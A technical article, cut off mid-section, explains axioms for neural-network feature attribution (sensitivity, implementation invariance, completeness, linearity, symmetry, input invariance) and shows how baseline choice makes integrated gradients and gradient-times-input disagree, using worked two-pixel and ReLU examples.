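# Attribution axioms and input invariance: which requirements can hold together

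## Attributions, baselines and the disagreement in one example

An attribution divides a machine-learning model's output on one input among the features of that input. If a neural network scores a photograph for the label "fireboat", the features are the pixels, and the attribution is a vector with one number per pixel. The number is positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute such vectors. Nobody has a list of the true contributions to check them against, so much of the debate over which method to trust has been about axioms, which are general requirements that any reasonable attribution should meet. Some of these axioms seem incompatible, and a model with two features is enough to show the apparent conflict.

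The model is a function $f$ that takes $n$ numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns one number $f(x)$. For a classifier, which returns one score per label, $f$ is the score of the label being explained. An attribution is a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $f(x)$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from explanation in general, which also includes rules, examples and counterfactual cases, and from causal analysis, which studies how a prediction would change under an outside intervention on a feature.

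### What attributions are for

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, tried their method on a range of networks, including one that graded diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. The attributions fell on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, and were negative inside the lesions and positive around their edges. A specialist with a borderline case could use such a map to judge whether the grade was based on the right part of the image.

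Another network classified questions by the type of answer they require. The attributions revealed a usable rule, that questions containing "total number" require a numeric answer, and a flawed one, in which the word "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer. In a chemistry model, several atoms of one molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the network's architecture, which did not fully convolve the atom and atom-pair features, so atoms of the same type with the same numbers of bonds could not contribute differently.

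In all of these cases somebody acts on the numbers, so it matters that different methods produce different numbers. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### The gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients

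The simplest method takes the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from a linear scoring model, where the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear. Close to any given image, though, a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score. So the attribution to feature $i$ is

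$$\mathrm{Grad}_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

A single backward pass through the network computes all $n$ of them. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the absolute values and interpreted a large value to mean that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

A slope is not yet a share of the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments whose combined value in ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, which is just what a person deciding where to put the next dollar needs to know. But suppose the investor put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$. The final capital is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 came from $x_1$ and 10,000 from $x_2$, and the ranking has flipped. Ancona and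 colleagues call the slope a local attribution and the share a global one. The rule that produced the shares is gradient times input:

$$\mathrm{GI}_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The rule needs more justification for a nonlinear model. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) also uses the Taylor expansion to justify it. The linear approximation around $x$ estimates the output at an input of all zeros as $f(x) - \sum_i x_i\, \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. The sum of the products therefore estimates $f(x) - f(0)$, with one term per feature. Gradient times input implicitly uses zero as its point of comparison, although its users don't have to specify one.

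Both formulas use the slope only at $x$, but a network's output can be nearly flat at $x$ in a feature on which it depends heavily. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted the output of an image classifier as they moved step by step from a baseline image to a real photograph. The score for the correct class rose early and then levelled off, so the slopes at the photograph give little information about which pixels raised it.

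Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects the slopes along the whole journey instead. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input against which to measure contributions. The method then runs along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the partial derivative for feature $i$ over that line, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

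$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice a sum over somewhere between 20 and 300 points on the line stands in for the integral. With a single point, taken at $x$ itself, and a baseline of zero, the formula collapses into gradient times input. For a linear function with weights $w_i$ the slope is the same everywhere, so the integral is just $w_i$ and

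$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - x_i').$$

That is all the calculus the example below needs.

### Why there has to be a baseline

The baseline is an extra choice, which Sundararajan and colleagues defend by pointing to how people assign blame. When people blame something, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Someone who blames a frozen pipe for a flood is comparing that day, usually without saying so, with one on which the pipe did not freeze and the kitchen stayed dry. There is no direct way to make a feature absent from a network's input, because every pixel has to hold some value, so a particular input has to represent absence.

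They recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has a model score near zero, so that the attributions can be treated as a division of the output itself. A near-zero score isn't enough, because an input can have one and still carry signal. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can give it a zero score for "elephant", and traces of the altered picture could then appear in the attributions. For image networks, they suggest a black image. For text, they suggest replacing each word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros. No actual text corresponds to that vector, but training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors, so a zero vector roughly represents an unimportant word.

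Zero is a common default baseline well beyond these cases, but it does not always mean that a feature is absent. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that uses blood sugar as a feature. A patient with a blood sugar of 0 would be dying, and the model may have learned this, yet IG with a zero baseline gives the feature an attribution of exactly 0 because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is 0. Black pixels also get zero attribution under a black baseline, even when they make up the object in the picture. A baseline is partly meant to keep a method from highlighting missing features, but a feature can equal its baseline value without being missing.

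The baseline can also change how credit is divided between features. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. From the baseline $(0,0)$, both features rise together, each has an average slope of $\tfrac12$, and IG gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. From $(1,0)$, only the second feature changes, and IG gives $(0,1)$, although the model and the prediction are the same. They hold that each answer is valid relative to its own baseline, and more generally that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, are less comfortable with this freedom. They describe the reference point as a hyperparameter, a setting left to the user, because the method does not determine it in advance, and the whole attribution depends on it.

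### One model in two encodings

Take the linear model

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2$$

and the input $x = (1,1)$, where the output is 5. It may help to think of the features as two pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, so that the input is a pair of white pixels. The gradient is $(2,3)$. Gradient times input is $(2 \cdot 1,\ 3 \cdot 1) = (2,3)$. IG with the baseline $(0,0)$ is $(2 \cdot (1-0),\ 3 \cdot (1-0)) = (2,3)$ as well. Everything agrees, and the two numbers add up to the output.

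Now suppose that whoever prepares the data decides to subtract 1 from every feature of every input. Black becomes $-1$ and white becomes 0. Write $z$ for the new numbers, so that $z_i = x_i - 1$. Fed with these, the old model would give wrong answers, but a change to its constant term repairs it:

$$g(z) = 2(z_1 + 1) + 3(z_2 + 1) = 2z_1 + 3z_2 + 5.$$

Kindermans and colleagues use the same repair for full networks. When every input shifts by a constant vector $m$, they replace the constant term $b$ of each first-layer neuron with $b - w^{\top} m$, where $w$ holds the neuron's weights. Here $b = 0$, $w = (2,3)$ and $m = (-1,-1)$, so the new constant term is 5. The weights stay the same, and each pair of pixels gets the same prediction after the shift as before.

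The two white pixels are now $z = (0,0)$, and $g(0,0) = 5$, as before. The gradient of $g$ is still $(2,3)$, but gradient times input is $(2 \cdot 0,\ 3 \cdot 0) = (0,0)$, and IG with the baseline $(0,0)$ is $(2 \cdot (0-0),\ 3 \cdot (0-0)) = (0,0)$.

| | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Model | $f(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ | $g(z) = 2z_1 + 3z_2 + 5$ |
| The two white pixels | $x = (1,1)$ | $z = (0,0)$ |
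| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | $(2,3)$ | $(2,3)$ |
| Gradient times input | $(2,3)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| IG, baseline $(0,0)$ | $(2,3)$ | $(0,0)$ |

The same two pixels account for the whole score in one column and none of it in the other, although the output is the same and the model is effectively the same. The only difference is the choice of zero point for the brightness scale. The fault could lie with the method, the baseline, or the requirement that the two attributions agree.

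A critic of the method can point out that the shift does not change the gradient. The problem comes from multiplying by $x_i$ or by $x_i - x_i'$, and a method without that factor would avoid it. However, this model's gradient is $(2,3)$ at every input, even when both pixels are black and the output is 0, so it is odd to call the gradient a division of the output.

The baseline could equally be at fault. The vector $(0,0)$ represents two black pixels before the shift and two white ones after it, so the two IG calculations compare the input with different images. But anyone who blames the baseline has to say what it should have been in the shifted encoding and why, given that many users leave it at zero.

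The product $x_1 x_2$ already had two attributions for one prediction, and a person who accepts both may see no reason why $(2,3)$ and $(0,0)$ have to match. The difference is harder to accept here because the user did not mean to ask a different question. They kept the same setting, "baseline zero", and the attribution still changed.

Deletion, a popular test of attributions, can't settle the disagreement because it needs a baseline too. It removes the features that an attribution ranks highest, one after another, and records how fast the model's score falls, but each removed feature has to be replaced with something. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the test with more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. They also proved that the problem already exists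 for linear models. If the test replaces features with zeros, gradient times input and IG are among the best methods; if it adds uniform random noise to them, the plain gradient is. This is because setting feature $i$ to zero changes a linear output by $w_i x_i$, whereas adding noise changes it by $w_i$ times the noise, which doesn't depend on $x_i$. On the two-pixel model, a deletion test would therefore favor the attribution that matches its choice of baseline.

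Sundararajan and colleagues had met a related problem. No empirical test they could think of could distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the data, so they turned to axioms, which they published with IG in 2017. In the same year, Kindermans and colleagues proposed a further axiom, that a shift like the one above should leave attributions unchanged. They used shifted images of handwritten digits as evidence, and in their acknowledgements they thank two of the three people who had proposed IG.

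## What sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness require

The 2017 list contains six axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues regarded Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance as fundamental, and found that the gradient and the other methods they examined each violated at least one of these two. Their framework came from the economics of cost-sharing, which studies how to divide the cost of a joint project among the people it serves. They expected axioms to help rule out faults of the method itself, but not to settle everything.

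Researchers still use the list to check new methods. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adapts IG to features that depend on one another, proves that its method satisfies every axiom but one and explains why it drops the remaining one.

Below, $A_i(x, x', f)$ is the attribution a method gives to feature $i$ for input $x$, baseline $x'$ and model $f$.

### Sensitivity, in two parts

Sensitivity(a) applies when an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$ differ in exactly one feature. If $f(x) \neq f(x')$, that feature must get a non-zero attribution, because only it can account for the change in output.

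The gradient fails this on a network with one feature and one ReLU, the common unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from then on. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, and this change must be due to the only feature. But the slope at 2 is 0, so the gradient and gradient times input both give the feature an attribution of 0. IG gives it 1, the full change in output. The slope is 1 along the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half, so the average slope is $\tfrac12$, which IG multiplies by the distance of 2.

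Deconvolutional networks and guided back-propagation, which send a modified gradient signal back through the network, have a related problem. Both discard a negative signal when it reaches a ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

$$p(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

Here the second feature can only lower the output, so its signal is never positive and its attribution is always zero. Yet when $x_1$ is greater than 1, raising $x_2$ from 0 to $x_1 - 1$ lowers the output to 0. Methods that fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near $x$ can also fail, because the neighbourhood they sample may lie entirely in a flat region.

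Sensitivity(b), which cost-sharing theorists call dummy, requires $A_i = 0$ if changing feature $i$ doesn't change the output, whatever values the other features have. Without this requirement, a method could credit pixels that don't affect the output.

The condition has to hold over all inputs. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that a local version, in which a feature gets zero whenever the model is flat in that feature near $x$, contradicts completeness. The local version also violates Sensitivity(a) in the one-ReLU network, where the output is constant near the input 2. It would give the feature zero there, but Sensitivity(a) requires a nonzero attribution.

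### Implementation invariance and discrete slopes

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they return the same output for every input, even if they differ internally. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for them. The reason is partly conceptual, since the task of dividing credit for the output among the inputs is defined without reference to the network's internals. It is also practical, since a network often has more parameters than are necessary to compute its function, and two training runs can therefore end with different parameters that compute the same function. If the attributions differed, the difference would depend only on which parameters training happened to produce.

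The gradient satisfies implementation invariance because a function's derivative does not depend on how the function is implemented. Back-propagation multiplies derivatives layer by layer, and the chain rule guarantees the same product for every way of splitting the function into layers.

Two other methods, DeepLIFT (developed by Shrikumar and colleagues) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), deal with the sensitivity problem by taking steps large enough to cross flat regions. For each unit in the network, they use a discrete slope, which is roughly the change in the unit's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in the unit's own input. They then combine these slopes through the layers using the chain rule, which doesn't hold in general for discrete slopes.

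In a simple chain of one-variable functions it does apply, because the differences in the middle cancel like fractions. (The inequality that Sundararajan and colleagues print to make their point is of this kind, and its two sides are actually equal.) The trouble starts when several features feed into one unit. The counterexample in their appendix does have this structure. It compares the network $p$ above with

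$$q(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

When $x_1 \geq 1$, the expression inside the outer ReLU is $x_1 - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ in both networks. When $x_1 < 1$, that expression is zero or negative in both, so both outputs are 0. $p$ and $q$ are therefore the same function. Their output rises from 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 1 at the input $(3,1)$.

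In $p$, the inner sum rises from $-1$ to $1$, but the outer ReLU's output rises only from 0 to 1, so its discrete slope is $\tfrac12$. The first feature adds 3 to the inner sum and the second subtracts 1, and DeepLIFT's rule halves both contributions. In $q$, the inner sum and the outer ReLU's output both rise from 0 to 1, so the contributions are not scaled down. The first feature adds only 2, because its own ReLU outputs 0 over the first unit of the feature's increase, and the second subtracts 1.

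| | Network $p$ | Network $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ | $(2,\ -1)$ |
| IG | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ |

Both networks subtract 1. $p$ does so after combining the features, so the reduction applies to both, while $q$ subtracts it from the first feature alone. Running the networks would not reveal this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP's attributions also differ between $p$ and $q$.

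*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) includes implementation invariance in its definition of an attribution method. Under that definition, a method takes only a function, an input and a baseline, so it has no access to the function's implementation.

Implementation invariance does not apply to the two-pixel example because the two models are different functions. Given the same input $(1,1)$, the original model $2x_1 + 3x_2$ returns 5 and the adjusted model $2z_1 + 3z_2 + 5$ returns 10. Their outputs agree only when the adjusted model receives the rewritten inputs. The axiom therefore allows their attributions to differ. A further requirement, input invariance, is needed to make them match.

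### Completeness and path methods

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i(x, x', f) = f(x) - f(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check that the accounting is comprehensive. It matters most when people use the score as a number, such as an insurance premium computed from a credit record, and not just to pick the top label. Completeness also makes the size of an attribution meaningful. In their chemistry model, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs $-3\%$. These percentages would be hard to interpret if the total could vary.

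IG has this property, and so does a much larger family. Let $\gamma(t)$, for $t$ from 0 to 1, be a continuous, piecewise smooth path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The path method for $\gamma$ gives feature $i$

$$A_i^\gamma(x, x', f) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\, \gamma_i'(t)\, dt,$$

the slope in feature $i$ times the speed at which that feature is moving, added up along the way. IG is the path method for the straight line.

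The attributions depend on the path from the baseline to the input. For $f = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the straight line gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. A path that raises $x_1$ to 1 before changing $x_2$ gives $(0, 1)$. On the first leg $x_2$ is 0, so the slope in $x_1$ is 0 and the first feature gets an attribution of 0. On the second leg $x_1$ is 1, so the slope in $x_2$ is 1 and the second feature gets an attribution of 1.

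Both attributions add up to 1, and the proof is the same for every path. Add up the integrals over all features:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i^\gamma = \int_0^1 \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\, \gamma_i'(t)\, dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt} f(\gamma(t))\, dt = f(x) - f(x').$$

The middle step is the chain rule and the last is the fundamental theorem of calculus. The proof requires the derivatives to exist almost everywhere along the path, which isn't guaranteed even if they exist almost everywhere in the input space. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The function has partial derivatives at almost every point of the plane but at no point of the diagonal. IG integrates along the diagonal here, so it is undefined.

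Completeness also gives users a numerical test. Because a finite sum approximates the integral, Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the attributions add up to approximately $f(x) - f(x')$, and to add steps if they don't. The usual number of steps brought the total within 5% of this difference, but they used up to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network.

Some variants of IG multiply the slope by a weight $g(t)$ to emphasise one part of the path. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that completeness then generally fails, because the attributions sum to $\int_0^1 g(t)\, \tfrac{d}{dt} f(\gamma(t))\, dt$. This can happen even when the weight averages 1 over the path, as $g(t) = 2t$ does. With this weight, the attributions for the earlier one-ReLU network sum to $\tfrac12$, although the output rises by 1, because all of the increase happens in the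 first half of the path, where the weight is below 1.

Completeness implies Sensitivity(a) for IG. If $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$, every other feature $j$ stays constant along the straight line between them, so its speed $\gamma_j'$ is 0 and its attribution is 0. By completeness, the attribution of feature $i$ is then $f(x) - f(x')$, which is nonzero if the outputs differ. The same argument works for every monotone path, meaning one on which no feature reverses direction, because a feature with the same value at both ends of such a path must stay constant along it.

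Sundararajan and colleagues state the implication without this restriction. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that it does not hold for attribution methods in general, or for paths that double back. One of their paths goes from $(0,0)$ up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. For $f = x_1 x_2 - x_1$, the slope in $x_2$ is 0 on the first leg, where $x_1 = 0$, and the slope in $x_1$ is 0 on the second, where $x_2 = 1$. On the third leg, the slope in $x_2$ is 1 and $x_2$ falls by 1. The resulting attribution, $(0, -1)$, is complete because $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = -1$. But the first feature has an attribution of 0, even though it is the only one that differs between the input and the baseline.

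### Linearity and symmetry

Suppose that someone combines two networks into a third, $a f_1 + b f_2$. Linearity requires the attributions to combine in the same way:

$$A_i(x, x', a f_1 + b f_2) = a\,A_i(x, x', f_1) + b\,A_i(x, x', f_2).$$

Sundararajan and colleagues want attributions to preserve whatever linear structure a network has. For example, if an ensemble averages the outputs of several models, its attributions should be the average of theirs. Path methods satisfy linearity because differentiation and integration are linear. They satisfy Sensitivity(b) because the network's slope with respect to a feature with no influence is 0 everywhere.

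Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output, as in a logistic model that depends only on $x_1 + x_2$. Symmetry-preservation requires symmetric features to receive equal attributions when they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. The path that raised $x_1$ before $x_2$ breaks this axiom because, for the symmetric product $x_1 x_2$, it attributed 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$.

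The conditions on the values are necessary. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider a stronger version in which symmetric features get equal attributions whatever their values, and prove that it is incompatible with completeness, Sensitivity(b) and linearity together. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, those three axioms give the attributions $(1,3)$, as shown in the linear case below, whereas the stronger version with completeness would require $(2,2)$.

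### Are path methods the only ones that qualify?

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues made two uniqueness claims that turned out to be false as stated, for different reasons. The first was that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. The second was that IG is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. If both had been true, anyone who accepted the axioms and wanted a single path would have had to accept IG.

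For the first claim they relied on a 2004 theorem about cost-sharing by the economist Eric Friedman. Lundstrom and colleagues compared cost-sharing with attribution for neural networks. In cost-sharing, the total cost never falls when someone demands more, is zero when nobody demands anything, and is divided into shares that are never negative. A neural network's output can fall as well as rise, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Friedman's theorem also covers averages of monotone path methods, because averaging methods that satisfy these axioms produces another method that does.

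The counterexample is the up-across-down path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, this time applied to $f = x_1 x_2$. It gives attributions of $(1, -1)$ and, like every path method, satisfies all four axioms. But $x_1 x_2$ never decreases as either feature rises from 0 to 1, so a monotone path would add up only non-negative slopes, and no average of monotone paths could produce the $-1$. In another example from the same paper, a path that circles the unit square clockwise $n$ times and then follows the diagonal to $(1,1)$ gives $(\tfrac12 + n,\ \tfrac12 - n)$ for the same function. The total is always 1 and the four axioms hold for every $n$, but the individual attributions can be arbitrarily large in magnitude.

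Lundstrom and colleagues repair this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If $f$ never decreases along any monotone path from $x'$ to $x$, then no feature may get a negative attribution. Moving a feature from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output in this case, so a negative attribution would make no sense. For continuously differentiable models, they proved that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b) and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a weighted average over monotone paths, with weights that may depend on $x$ and $x'$ but not on $f$.

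The proof first shifts and reflects the coordinates so that the baseline is zero and every feature increases on the way to the input. The model may still decrease in places, but its slopes are bounded, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing. The new axiom, non-decreasing positivity, then makes the attributions of this modified model non-negative, as Friedman's theorem requires. By linearity, subtracting the attributions of the added function gives those of the original model. The result also extends to networks with ReLUs, as long as the paths don't run along the kinks, the way the diagonal did for $\max(x_1, x_2)$.

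They left open whether the original four axioms admit only averages of path methods when paths are allowed to double back. Such paths can arise when researchers attribute an output to a neuron inside the network, because the neuron's value can rise and fall while the input moves steadily along a straight line.

The claim about symmetry failed separately. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, observed that the axiom only constrains features with equal input values and equal baseline values. A method can use the straight line in those cases and bend the path in all others. An explicit example appears in the 2023 version of *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, for models with two features between 0 and 1:

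$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\, t^{(x_i - x_i')^2}.$$

The path is straight when both features change by the same amount. From $(0,0)$ to $(1, \tfrac12)$, however, the path is $(t,\ \tfrac12 t^{1/4})$, and the second feature changes mostly near the start. For $x_1 x_2$ this gives attributions of $(\tfrac25, \tfrac1{10})$, whereas IG gives $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. Lerma and Lucas called their own counterexample artificial and saw no reason to replace the straight line, which is still the simplest path with the desired properties. That seems right, but the choice of IG then rests on simplicity as well as the axioms.

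Lundstrom and Razaviyayn found that a stronger symmetry axiom also does not single out IG. They can single it out among monotone path methods by adding affine scale invariance, which concerns changes of units, and they prove several other characterisations. Sarpong and Commey agree that these results strengthen the case for IG but deny that the results remove the need for assumptions, since each characterisation starts from a chosen class of methods.

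Averaging over paths also allows a well-known alternative to IG, Baseline Shapley (BShap). It switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that BShap satisfies the same axioms as IG, including symmetry-preservation, although it is not a single-path method. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, IG gives $(1,0)$ because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input, while BShap gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. They thought a preference between these answers was somewhat subjective. They objected to BShap on practical grounds, because an image of 100 by 100 pixels has $10{,}000!$ orders and half-switched images may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

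### What the axioms force on a linear model

On a linear model all of these differences vanish. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness, Sensitivity(b) and linearity determine the attribution completely, with no mention of paths. Let

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b.$$

Start with the function that just returns $x_j$. It doesn't depend on any other feature, so Sensitivity(b) gives the others zero, and completeness leaves $x_j - x_j'$ for feature $j$. The constant $b$ depends on no feature at all, so by Sensitivity(b) it contributes nothing to any attribution. Linearity puts the pieces together:

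$$A_j(x, x', f) = w_j\,(x_j - x_j').$$

They describe the result as gradient times input, which is accurate when the baseline is zero.

In the two-pixel model, any method that satisfies these three axioms and keeps the baseline at $(0,0)$ therefore gives the same two conflicting attributions as IG.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to smooth nonlinear models by approximating the model with a linear function around some point $x_0$ and applying the formula above to the linear part. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the attribution of the remainder is a vector of length at most $\tfrac12 L n M$, where $n$ is the number of features, $M$ measures the model's maximum curvature, and $L$ measures how much the attributions can change when the model's outputs change slightly. They infer that all such methods resemble gradient times input when the model is nearly linear, and may share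 its weaknesses, such as a tendency to act as an edge detector.

This part is less convincing than the linear case. The bound grows with the number of features, so it is of little use for an image unless the curvature is tiny. It also requires a finite $L$, which IG does not have. Adding the ripple $\varepsilon \sin(k x_1)\cos(k x_2)$ to a model changes its output by at most $\varepsilon$. But the ripple has steep slopes, and between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ it changes IG's first attribution by about $\varepsilon k/2$, which grows without limit as $k$ does. BShap does not have this problem because it only uses the model's outputs.

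Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and Sensitivity(b) are too restrictive. They keep only linearity and build attributions from very simple models. A defender of the axioms could answer that, for a linear model, most people would want a feature's attribution to be its weight times the distance it has moved anyway.

Their second result is harder to avoid. A method that drops the baseline and requires the attributions to add up to the output $f(x)$ itself, for every model and every input, contradicts Sensitivity(b). If a model returns the same number $c \neq 0$ for every input, no feature has any influence, so Sensitivity(b) requires every attribution to be zero. The attributions then add up to 0, not $c$.

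The shifted two-pixel model has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. At $z = (0,0)$ its output of 5 is its constant term, which belongs to neither pixel. Subtracting $f(x')$ solves the problem because the constant cancels. A baseline with a score of zero doesn't always exist, since a nonzero constant model has none.

### The baseline remains a free choice

Completeness therefore needs a baseline $x'$, but none of the six axioms helps to choose one, because each takes $x'$ as given. Taimeskhanov and Garreau define completeness for a single fixed baseline, while other researchers usually require the equation to hold for every possible baseline. Neither definition favors a particular baseline.

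In addition to the axioms, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline with a near-zero score and no signal, but this advice doesn't always determine a single baseline. They accept that a black image and an image of pure noise both represent the absence of objects, and they slightly prefer black because it may produce cleaner pictures of edges. Some later methods average IG over many baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues adapted the axioms to these methods, so that the attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines, but the user still has to choose the baselines.

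In the two-pixel model, IG gives attributions of $(2,3)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ and $(0,0)$ with the baseline $(1,1)$, and it satisfies all six axioms in both cases. The axioms don't specify whether the baseline should stay at $(0,0)$ when someone subtracts 1 from every pixel.

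## Input invariance and the experiment behind it

Kindermans and colleagues named the further requirement input invariance. It requires a saliency method to "mirror the sensitivity of the model with respect to transformations of the input". They offered it as a second invariance axiom, alongside implementation invariance. They use "saliency method" for any method that scores the features of an input, whether or not the scores have a meaningful sum. For images, such a method usually produces a heatmap, in which the colour of each pixel shows its score.

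The sentence covers every possible transformation and leaves open what mirroring would amount to in each case. For their experiment they narrowed it to a case with a definite answer. Someone adds the same vector $m$ to every input and adjusts the network so that every prediction stays as it was. The adjusted network responds to a change in any pixel exactly as the original did, so the heatmap should stay the same too. If $A(x, f)$ is the heatmap for input $x$ and model $f$, the condition is

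$$A(x + m,\ f_2) = A(x,\ f_1) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

where $f_1$ is the original network and $f_2$ the adjusted one.

This condition does not include a baseline because the rule for choosing one counts as part of the method. The experiment tests IG with an all-zeros baseline separately from IG with a black-image baseline, and the two get different results.

### Building the second network

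The second network comes from the repair used in the two-pixel example, which changes only the constant term, or bias, of each first-layer neuron, from $b$ to $b - w \cdot m$. Before its ReLU, the neuron then computes

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b,$$

which is the same number as before. The later layers receive only the outputs of the first, so all their activations agree as well, and $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for every $x$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ shows that the gradients also agree on each pair of inputs:

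$$\nabla f_2(x + m) = \nabla f_1(x).$$

The second network needs no training, which is an advantage because two separately trained networks would have different weights, and their heatmaps could differ for reasons unrelated to the encoding.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), a study of attacks that reconstruct training images from a trained network, uses the same bias adjustment to obscure what the attacker knows about the data in advance. It justifies adjusting the bias instead of retraining by claiming that training on the shifted data, from a correspondingly shifted starting point, would converge to the same network. This isn't true in general for plain gradient descent, because each step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input value it multiplies, so shifting the inputs changes the steps. The adjusted network still works, but training on the shifted data might have produced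 a different one.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron has its own bias, so the adjustment works for any $m$, even an image. A standard convolutional layer uses one bias per filter at all positions. That bias can absorb a uniform shift (except at the borders, if the layer pads the image with zeros), but not one that varies across the image. For such a network, it is simpler to add an initial step that subtracts $m$, so that $f_2(z) = f_1(z - m)$. This works for any model.

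### Handwritten digits in two encodings

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their first network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units each, and they trained it for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) with stochastic gradient descent. They say the experiment uses a convolutional network, but they describe a multi-layer perceptron, which is a plain fully connected network. The first network took pixel values between 0 and 1, and the second took values between $-1$ and 0, so $m$ was $-1$ at every pixel. Both classified 98.3% of the images correctly. They acknowledge that other networks do better on this task, but say that the difference in performance does not significantly affect their findings.

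They sorted the methods into three groups. The first is the gradient. The second is signal methods, which try to isolate the input patterns that activate neurons in higher layers. Two examples are guided back-propagation and PatternNet. PatternNet replaces the weights with patterns estimated from data when it sends a signal back through the network.

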